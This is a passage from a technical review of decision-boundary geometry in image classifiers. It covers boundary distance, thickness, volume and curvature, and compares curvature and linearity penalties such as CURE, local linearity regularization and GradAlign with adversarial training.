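Part of the contrast depends on where an attack stops. An example that has only just crossed the boundary will have low persistence whatever the boundary's shape. Two of Bell's other observations avoid this problem. In one, he followed the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial example that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", and persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would have been the same at equal distances on either side.

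He also added increasing amounts of noise to such an adversarial example. The label "indigo bunting" soon became rare, and "goldfinch" returned for a while before other classes replaced it. If a flat boundary separated these two classes, at least half of the noisy copies would have stayed on the bunting side at any noise level.

A very slight curve in the boundary is enough to explain this. Noise moves an image in all n directions at once, so if the boundary curves away from the original image with average curvature κ, the gap between it and its tangent plane is about σ²nκ/2. For an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.1, this gap exceeds σ once the radius of curvature is below about 7,500. Paiton's group measured negative mean curvature in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which is the sign this explanation requires. So a region of adversarial examples can be broad in 50 well-chosen directions even though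 random noise rarely lands in it, which preserves part of the original pocket idea.

### Distance in coarse and fine patterns

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked which directions have a nearby boundary. They split images into wave patterns ranging from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), then ran DeepFool with its perturbations restricted to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low frequencies and far in high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

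To check whether the data or the architecture causes this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely reversed. The boundary lay close to the images in whichever frequencies carried information about the class.

They then kept only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in CIFAR-10. A network trained on these images had a decision boundary that was distant in the missing frequencies, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only about 3 points lower. The missing frequencies are 2,304 directions in which the training images don't vary. The frozen-weights argument by Melamed's group, that a network should stay sensitive to such directions, is about fully connected first layers. A convolutional filter has only a few weights, which determine its response to all frequencies, so training on coarse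 patterns also changes how it responds to fine ones.

After a network trained on the original images was trained for a few more epochs on images with the high frequencies filtered out, its boundary was no longer close to the images in the high-frequency directions. A lack of data in a direction is therefore not enough to bring the boundary close in that direction. This supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the vulnerable directions carry real information about the class.

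Adversarial training increased the distance from the data to the boundary most in high frequencies, even though the perturbations it used on CIFAR-10 were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to training being sensitive to small shifts in the data. In one artificial dataset, the classes lay at +ε and −ε along one direction and alternated in stripes 10 units apart along another. A network could use the stripes and keep its boundary about 5 units from the data, or use the first direction and keep it at most about ε away. Networks used the stripes when ε was below 0.2 and the first direction when it was above 0.5, which put the boundary much closer to the data. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. The researchers conjecture that training favours boundaries that let straight paths connect the examples of a class, even when another boundary would be further from the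 data.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a network's confidence changes as an image crosses the boundary. Take two inputs xᵣ and xₛ that the network assigns to classes i and j, and let g(x) be the probability of i minus the probability of j. The boundary thickness is

Θ = E[ ‖xᵣ − xₛ‖ ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ], with x(t) = t xᵣ + (1 − t) xₛ.

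The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where g lies between α and β and 0 elsewhere, so Θ is the average length of the part of the line where confidence is in that range. In the main experiments, xᵣ is a training image, xₛ is an adversarial example made from it, α is 0 and β is 0.75. With α = 0, β = 1 and xₛ at the nearest boundary point, the length for a single image is its boundary distance.

For a two-class linear classifier with a logistic output, the thickness at these settings is 1.95/‖w‖, while the boundary distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In the earlier example f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, where the point (4, 2) is 2 away from the boundary, the thickness is 0.39. Multiplying f by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 but doesn't move the boundary or change any predicted class. A network can therefore have a thin boundary just because its predictions are very confident.

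On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found the thinnest boundaries in networks trained without a weight penalty, thicker ones with a standard penalty and the thickest with mixup. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which directly encourages gradual changes in confidence. The networks with thicker boundaries were also more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test robustness. The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

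However, a thick boundary doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks. Mixup networks kept only 2.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A variant that also blends in images of pure noise, labelled as an extra class, thickened the boundary further and raised that accuracy to 11.7%. The gain was larger against perturbations made for another network, where accuracy rose from 46% to 78%. Since confidence can change without moving the boundary, thickness seems more useful as a sign of how a network was trained than as a measure of how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

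### The volume of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the surface area of the decision boundary within a region of input space. A thin layer extending a distance ε on each side of the boundary has a volume of about 2ε times that area. To estimate the layer's volume, they draw 100,000 random points and use the fast gradient sign method to count how many have an adversarial example within ε. This gives a lower bound, because a one-step attack can miss a nearby boundary.

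The volume formula requires L2 distances, but they use the L-infinity norm and argue that the two differ by a nearly constant factor. They put this factor at about 0.8, which can't be right because an L2 distance is never shorter than the corresponding L-infinity distance. Their derivation omits a factor of √n, and including it gives the 44 used above for CIFAR-10. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between networks with the same input size.

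The study measured the boundary volume in small boxes around training images and around boundary points that lie between images of different classes. It compared ten networks at each dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout. The abstract's statement that volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy therefore fits only the volume around training images, and only roughly.

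Fully connected networks gave less consistent results. On MNIST, the volume around training images was again smallest near the best dropout rate, but the volume between classes fell with one optimizer and rose with another. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume around training images fell steadily, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was largest. The CIFAR-10 results were noisy, with three peaks in accuracy.

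These volumes are also only loosely related to adversarial examples. In the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, the random points were typically an L2 distance of 1.6 from the training image, while Paiton and colleagues found the nearest boundary of an ordinary network at a distance of 0.1.

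## How curved the boundary is

The 50 perpendicular directions that Paiton and colleagues found around every CIFAR-10 image suggest that real boundaries bend. Measurements near ordinary images consistently show slight bending in most directions and strong bending in a few. The measurements are otherwise harder to compare because papers use different formulas and opposite sign conventions.

### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

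A boundary in n-dimensional space can bend by a different amount in each of the n − 1 directions along it. To calculate them, let F = fᵢ − fⱼ be the score of the image's own class minus the score of a rival class. F is positive at the image and zero on the boundary. At a boundary point z, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the image's side. Let N be the unit vector in that direction, v a unit vector along the boundary, and H the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives.

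After a sideways step of length t along v, the boundary is at some height h above its tangent plane, counted as positive on the image's side. To second order,

F(z + tv + hN) ≈ h‖∇F‖ + ½t² vᵀHv.

Setting this to zero gives h = −t² vᵀHv / (2‖∇F‖). A circle of radius R departs from its tangent line by about t²/(2R), so the boundary bends like a circle whose curvature, 1/R, is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

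The shape operator combines these values for all directions along the boundary:

S = −PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − NNᵀ.

The matrix P removes the part of a vector that points along the normal. The eigenvectors of S that are tangent to the boundary are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the n − 1 principal curvatures. Their average is the mean curvature.

For a plane, F is linear, so H and all the curvatures are zero. For an image inside a circle of radius R, take F = R² − x₁² − x₂². Then H is −2 times the identity matrix and the gradient has length 2R on the circle, so κ = 2/(2R) = 1/R. If the image is outside the circle, F changes sign and κ = −1/R. So κ is positive when the boundary bends towards the image and negative when it bends away. Multiplying F by ten doesn't change κ, so a network's boundary doesn't become more curved just because the network is more confident.

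Paiton and colleagues use this sign convention. Other papers omit the minus sign or subtract the scores in the opposite order, and either change reverses the sign. Curvature has units of one over length, so it is 255 times smaller for the same boundary when pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

### Curvature in piecewise linear networks

The formula fails for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains that the Hessian of such a network vanishes inside each linear region and concentrates on the borders between regions. The boundary's curvature is therefore "either zero or undefined" (*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*).

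A polygon with 1,000 equal sides has the same problem. Its sides are straight and its curvature is undefined at the corners, but from a distance it looks like a circle of radius R. The boundary turns by 2π/1,000 at each corner, and each side is about 2πR/1,000 long, so the turn per unit of length is about 1/R. We get a sensible curvature if we measure over a distance that includes many corners.

One way to do this is to compare gradients a finite distance δ apart:

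Hv ≈ [∇F(z + δv) − ∇F(z)] / δ.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) notes that this captures larger-scale changes in the gradient, with δ setting the scale. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead takes the Hessian of the network's output averaged over Gaussian noise, so the width of the noise sets the scale.

A third way is to replace the ReLUs with smooth units such as softplus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches a ReLU as β grows. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses small values of β to keep curvature low. The second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4, so raising β from 10 to 100 increases the peak from 2.5 to 25 but changes the function by less than 0.07 anywhere. The curvature at a single point can therefore be very large even if the boundary hardly bends over the length of a perturbation.

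### Connected regions with mostly flat boundaries

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first asked whether a class region is connected or made up of many separate pieces. They took pairs of inputs that CaffeNet gave the same label and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. If the straight line left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point inside the region and repeated the procedure on each half of the path.

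The search succeeded for all 3,000 pairs, 1,000 of each kind: two ordinary images, an image and an adversarial example, and an image and perturbed noise. The paths were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. Fawzi and colleagues checked closely spaced points along each path rather than every point, so the results are strong evidence that the pairs are connected but not a proof.

The near-straightness is less surprising than it sounds, because a path that short can still bend once and pass 0.7% of its length to one side of the straight line. Small detours should usually be enough to keep the path inside the region, since perturbations much smaller than the image can move almost any input into a chosen class. The regions still aren't convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

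They measured the principal curvatures for two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, so on average the boundary bends away from the image.

Many images share the strongly curved directions. Fawzi's group combined the principal directions from 100 training images into a 200-dimensional subspace, and boundaries near new images were also unusually curved along its leading directions. They then measured how much of various changes to an image lay in this subspace. Squaring their ratios of lengths gives these shares of squared length:

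| Change to an image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 6% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 41% | 36% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 0.8% |

The last row fits the tilting account because it means natural images vary less in the curved directions than in random ones. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise perpendicular to it.

### Detecting adversarial examples by the sign of curvature

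An earlier version of the same work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), describes in detail how to use the bias in sign to detect adversarial examples. The detector estimates the mean curvature by averaging vᵀSv over random directions v and over all rival classes. To save time, it computes S at the input rather than at the nearest boundary point. It classifies an image as clean if the estimate is low and as adversarial if it is high.

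With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. It also used the rival class with the highest curvature to predict an attacked image's original label, and was correct for 92% of images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

The method works because a DeepFool example lies just across the boundary from the original image. Both are near the same piece of boundary, but their predicted classes differ, so F and the curvature change sign. A boundary that bends away from the original image therefore bends towards the adversarial example. Detection got worse when Fawzi's group made the perturbations two or five times as long, because the example was then further from that piece of boundary. An attacker who knows about the detector could probably evade it by lengthening the perturbation.

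One table in the 2017 version reports positive mean curvature for 97% of original images on LeNet and 94% on NiN, although the curvature there is negative according to the paper's text and detector. A missing minus sign probably explains the mismatch. Fawzi's formula, vᵀHv/‖∇F‖, is positive for a boundary that bends away from the image if F is the score of the image's own class minus that of the rival class. The detector subtracts in the opposite order, so its sign matches the one used here.

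### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, five from each class. They used the first ten perpendicular directions found around each image. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s had exponential linear units instead of ReLUs. Their second derivative jumps at zero but stays finite, so the formula applies almost everywhere.

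They compared boundary points between an image and an adversarial example with boundary points between two test images. The mean curvature was larger in magnitude between an image and an adversarial example. For the ordinary network it also tended to be negative there, which agrees with what Fawzi's group found. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

To measure curvature within a subspace, they restricted the shape operator to it by computing QSQᵀ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Curvature was much stronger in the subspaces of adversarial directions than in random ones. For example, if one principal curvature is 1 and the other 3,070 are zero, the expected curvature along a random direction is the mean curvature, only about 0.0003.

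Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near adversarial examples and between test images. The difference was smaller in random subspaces, as one would expect if the ordinary network's curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects curvature and distance more than architecture or test accuracy does. They found largely the same curvature patterns in WideResNet-70-16, though they checked only ten images and eight directions per image. The conclusion fits these networks well, but both architectures are residual convolutional networks, and the comparison covers one form of adversarial training. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once because results had varied little between runs on MNIST.

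### Were the earlier formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues also claim to correct earlier curvature formulas. One is from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016), which found that some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. Its formula, PHP/‖∇F‖, differs from the shape operator above only in sign.

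Paiton's group tested Poole and colleagues' formula on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, where every principal curvature is 1/r. For n = 10 and r = 1, they report an average error of 0.1. The formula gives nine correct values of 1 and a zero for the normal direction, which has no principal curvature because it doesn't lie along the boundary. Counting that zero as an error of 1 and averaging over ten values gives the reported 0.1. The same calculation gives 1/(nr) in general, which matches the reported error for every dimension and radius they tried.

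So Poole's formula is correct along the boundary, and it agrees with the expression Paiton's group derives in an appendix. The other criticism is stronger. A 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and both versions of Fawzi's paper write P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without dividing the gradient by its length. This matrix is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise it can mix the normal direction into the principal directions and distort the principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier measurements may still be correct for the cases they covered. The agreement on negative mean curvature suggests any such error did not reverse the main result.

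### Why the mean curvature is negative

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found positive curvature in the shared directions that help to explain universal perturbations. This is compatible with a negative mean, because they chose the subspace with the most positive average curvature, and a few directions can have positive curvature even if the average over all 3,071 is negative.

The choice of boundary points probably explains part of the negative bias. If the boundary is wavy, the point nearest to the image is the tip of a bump that sticks out towards the image, and the boundary bends away on every side. More precisely, if the nearest boundary point is at distance d, no part of the boundary can enter the ball of radius d around the image, so no principal curvature at that point can exceed 1/d. Negative curvatures have no such limit. With the median distances from the previous section, the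 limit is about 10 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.25 for the adversarially trained one.

Such bumps may also explain how the boundary can be close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions and still have negative mean curvature. Different bumps, perhaps from different rival classes, could approach the image from different sides. A single bowl-shaped boundary around the image would instead have positive curvature.

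### Curvature and vulnerability

Curvature doesn't determine how far the boundary is from an image. The linear classifier tilted by 89° had a flat boundary only 0.017 from the class means. A curved boundary can be much further away. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 with the image at its centre, it is 1 away in every direction, and every principal curvature is as high as it can be at that distance. Curvature affects how the boundary continues to either side of its nearest point, which matters for random noise and for perturbations shared between images.

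A flat boundary doesn't imply a linear score. If the score is F(x) = e^(x₁) − 1, the boundary is the flat surface x₁ = 0. At x₁ = 3, the first-order estimate |F|/‖∇F‖ puts the boundary 0.95 away, but the true distance is 3. The estimate is wrong because the gradient changes along the normal, which the shape operator doesn't measure.

More robust networks tend to have flatter boundaries. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature from predicted labels alone, by fitting circles to the boundary in two-dimensional slices. At every distance he compared, ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks had higher average curvature than networks trained for robustness. The pattern was less consistent among the robust networks. Of three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 attacks, the most robust had higher estimated curvature than the second most robust in all five distance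 ranges.

Sun's CIFAR-10 measurements cover L2 distances from 1 to 6, while the nearest boundary of an ordinary network is typically 0.1 away from an input. The measurements are therefore better evidence about the boundary's overall shape than about the part that the smallest perturbations cross.

Some of the correlation could also come from a change of scale. If training pushed the boundary eight times further from an image without changing its shape, every curvature would fall to an eighth of its value. The boundary would be flatter and the network more robust, but the flattening wouldn't have caused the robustness. Multiplying curvature by distance removes this effect when one compares nearest boundary points. Sun's measure includes this factor, but he compares networks at equal distances, where a stretched copy of the same boundary can still look flatter.

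*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* gives another reason not to treat curvature as the cause. In its experiments, networks could often still classify images reduced to their components along relatively few of the most curved directions. The flattest directions contributed little. The networks therefore use the curved directions to recognize ordinary images, and attacks exploit the same directions.

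The experiments also recovered these directions without measuring curvature, by collecting DeepFool perturbations from many images and finding the directions they shared. This makes geometric sense because moving a short distance along a principal direction turns the boundary's normal by the curvature times that distance, so the normals near different images can differ most in strongly curved directions. Curvature may therefore largely identify the directions to which a network is sensitive, while the size of the network's scores and gradients determines how close the boundary is. Testing whether curvature itself makes networks vulnerable would require changing it without also training on adversarial examples.

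## Does making networks flatter or more linear make them robust?

Adversarial training makes decision boundaries flatter. To test whether the flatness itself protects against attacks, researchers have trained networks with a penalty on curvature or nonlinearity instead of using adversarial examples. Several of these networks became much more robust, but most of the penalties also shrink the network's gradients. The experiments that best separate the two effects suggest that smaller gradients matter more.

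### A bound from the gradient and the curvature

The penalties usually act on the loss, not directly on the boundary. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and two colleagues derived a bound that connects the two. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. Let g be the length of the loss gradient at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is its strongest upward curvature in any direction. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a perturbation of L2 length r raises it by at most

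gr + ½νr².

The label can change only if this is at least c. Solving for r gives

r ≥ (g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 ).

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/g, the usual first-order estimate. The table gives the bound for c = 1.

| Gradient length g | ν = 0 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.073 |

With gradient size g = 1, raising the curvature ν from 0 to 100 cuts the guaranteed distance from 1 to 0.13. With a perfectly linear loss and g = 10, the guaranteed distance is only 0.1, so linearity alone doesn't ensure a large one. A small gradient alone doesn't either, since at ν = 100 reducing g from 1 to 0.1 barely increases the distance.

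If an attacker moves along the most curved direction u, the same formula gives the distance needed, with g replaced by the gradient's component along u. This distance is an upper bound on r and equals the lower bound when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after a few epochs of adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The two bounds are therefore often close. For g = 1 and ν = 100, a cosine of 0.43 gives an upper bound of 0.14.

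The quadratic approximation can fail badly when a network is very confident. For example, the earlier linear classifier f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 has f = 10 at the point (4, 2). With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss there is so close to zero that its gradient and curvature nearly vanish. The formula therefore gives a minimum distance to the boundary of about 35, when the actual distance is 2.

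### Penalizing curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group turned the bound into a training method called CURE, for curvature regularization. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over normally distributed random vectors z. Averaging over many directions is expensive, and only a few of them are strongly curved. CURE therefore uses one direction per image, the sign of the gradient, which tends to be strongly curved. The penalty is

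‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign ∇ℓ(x) / ‖sign ∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ is the loss and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant.

Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs with the CURE penalty raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger WideResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. CURE lowered the networks' accuracy on unaltered images from about 95% to 81–83%. On a dataset of house numbers, with a limit of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. CURE also takes less computation, because its penalty needs two gradient computations per step, while a strong attack needs around ten.

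The group concluded that adversarial training works because it lowers curvature. The results show that a network can become fairly robust without training on adversarial examples. But they don't isolate the effect of curvature, because the penalty also falls when all gradients shrink. For example, halving the loss everywhere would cut the penalty to a quarter without making the loss any more linear.

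### Hidden gradients

A penalty can also make a network look robust by making its gradients less useful to an attack, an effect known as gradient masking. At (4, 2), for example, the linear classifier above would incur almost no curvature penalty, and its loss would have little gradient for an attack to use.

To detect masking, one can attack with more steps and random starts, follow the difference between two class scores instead of the loss, or use attacks that need no gradients. When Moosavi-Dezfooli's group increased PGD to 100 steps, the WideResNet's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and their gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%. This is good evidence that most of CURE's gain was real.

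Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later tested CURE with a stronger attack. The attack targets each wrong class in turn, optimizing the difference between class scores for 200 steps, and restarts from 20 random points. The published CURE network kept 37.6% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for a published adversarially trained network. CURE therefore still improved robustness, but the claim that it performs on par with adversarial training seems overstated.

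### Penalizing departures from linearity

Qin and colleagues proposed a penalty of their own, called local linearity regularization. It measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the allowed perturbations:

γ = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |.

By the triangle inequality, no allowed perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. Training therefore minimizes

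ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ* takes a search much like PGD, but a few steps can be enough.

The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Qin's group trained all four networks with the same smooth units. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances robustness against accuracy.

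| Training | Unaltered images | Attack on the strongest wrong class | Attack on every wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Local linearity regularization | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

The stronger attack changed the ranking. It lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 5.5 points, but that of the network with the linearity penalty by only 2.2. The larger drop suggests some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network. If the loss is close to linear, a simple attack already finds nearly the worst perturbation, so a stronger one gains little.

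On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearity regularization reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate on unaltered images (72.7% against 69.2%). It trained in 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware, because its search for δ* used 2 steps while adversarial training used 30. The 7-point gap in accuracy under attack is too large to be sampling error, even though the test covered only 1,000 images. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack, and the linearity penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points.

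Much of the gain on ImageNet came from the term that penalizes the gradient. With the linearity term alone, accuracy under attack was 41.3%, less than 2 points higher than with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, training a slightly smaller network without the gradient term lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4%.

Even the linearity term alone restrains the gradient. The standard classification loss is a curved function of the class scores, so it can stay close to linear around a correctly classified image only if the scores change little. Qin and colleagues make this precise with the bound

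|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p)(γ + e) ),

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p is close to 1, e is negligible and γ is 0.02, no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than 0.2 to first order. A network that satisfies this penalty is therefore both more linear and less sensitive, and its robustness could come from either.

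### Separating curvature from gradient size

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated the two effects more cleanly. They define normalized curvature as

‖H‖ / ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so a network can't lower it just by shrinking its gradients.

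Instead of computing Hessians during training, they limit the curvature of each layer. For two functions of one variable, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) · f₁′.

The curvature of the whole network therefore depends on the curvature of each layer and on how much the earlier layers magnify their input. The researchers used a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), penalized its sharpness, and capped how much the convolution and batch normalization layers can magnify a signal. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

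| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Unaltered images | L2 attack, 0.1 | L2 attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
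| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalized curvature to a quarter without shrinking the gradient added only about 2 points of accuracy under attack. Penalizing the gradient added 23 points at a perturbation size of 0.1, although it left curvature higher than in the low-curvature network. The network trained with CURE had the same average gradient length as the one trained with the gradient penalty and was almost as robust, even though its normalized curvature was 30% higher. So CURE's robustness in this comparison probably comes mostly from smaller gradients.

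Low curvature helped more once the gradient was also small, adding 2.3 points at size 0.1 and 4.6 points at size 0.2. The bound predicts this pattern, because the curvature term ½νr² grows faster with r than the gradient term gr. But the bound suggests that low curvature alone should have helped more than it did. With c = 1 and the average values in the table, the bound rises from 0.016 for the ordinary network to about 0.025 for the low-curvature network. This is only a rough check, because averages can hide large differences between images.

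Srinivas and colleagues prove that a small gradient and low curvature together limit how much the loss can change. They describe low curvature as necessary for robustness, but the proof doesn't establish this, because a network with high curvature could still be robust if its loss curved in harmless directions.

The ranking stayed the same under a stronger attack from the RobustBench software. Accuracy was 22% for the ordinary network, 24% for the low-curvature one, 50% with the gradient penalty and 52% with both. Adversarial training reached 55%. CURE combined with a gradient penalty reached 61%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2.5 points. The adversarial training was mild, with three attack steps and an L2 limit of 0.1, so these results don't show that penalties outperform adversarial training at its usual strength.

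*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a gradient penalty also makes ImageNet networks about 100 times more linear. The measure used is the squared error of a linear approximation to the loss, not divided by the size of the gradient. A penalty that made every change in the loss ten times smaller would therefore reduce this measure 100-fold, even if the loss stayed as curved as before relative to its gradient.

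### Smoother activation functions

Another way to lower curvature is to change only the activation function. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, did this for networks that also received adversarial training. One family of functions they used is

x / (1 + e^(−βx)),

which is close to a straight line for small β and close to a ReLU for large β. Its second derivative is at most β/2. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

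| β | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Lower curvature almost closed the gap in robustness between training and test images by making the networks less robust on the training images. Robustness on test images also fell slightly. On CIFAR-100, the activation function with β = 1 beat a ReLU at the end of training, by 24.3% to 18.8%, because the ReLU network had become less robust late in training. When Singla and colleagues picked the best epoch for each, the two were equal at about 26%.

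Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a wider range and found that robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, across several architectures, datasets and forms of adversarial training. On this evidence, making the units as smooth as possible does not make a network most robust. The best function in the table has a value of 5, which is within this range. They argue that too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much leads training to sharp minima of the loss, which generalize poorly.

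### When single-step training fails

Linearity matters more directly when adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead of PGD. FGSM takes a single step, which reaches the worst perturbation in the allowed box if the loss is linear there. When the loss is not linear, the network can learn to resist that step while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image no longer indicated the gradient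 nearby.

The same thing happened in a network with one layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels, so slight random noise could switch many units on or off and change the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

A common remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this helps mainly by making the training perturbations shorter, since the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the length, and not by making them more varied, as earlier researchers had thought. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start only postponed the failure, and networks trained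 with it at 10/255 still ended at 0% robust accuracy.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the box. With it, FGSM training didn't collapse even at 32/255. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network can't satisfy it by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE. It makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

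ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids that cost. As *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes it, the method picks two random points a and b in the box and a random point between them, then penalizes

| ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) |².

This takes three evaluations of the loss and no extra gradients. For a quadratic loss, the expression inside the bars equals ½α(1 − α)(a − b)ᵀH(a − b) up to sign, so ELLE penalizes curvature along random directions. It also prevents the collapse for large perturbations and long training schedules.

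Qin and colleagues observed the same failure with two attack steps. Networks trained with one or two steps of PGD had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while those trained with four steps had 45.9%. When they used their linearity penalty instead of adversarial training, accuracy was 1.6% with one step and 44.5% with two.

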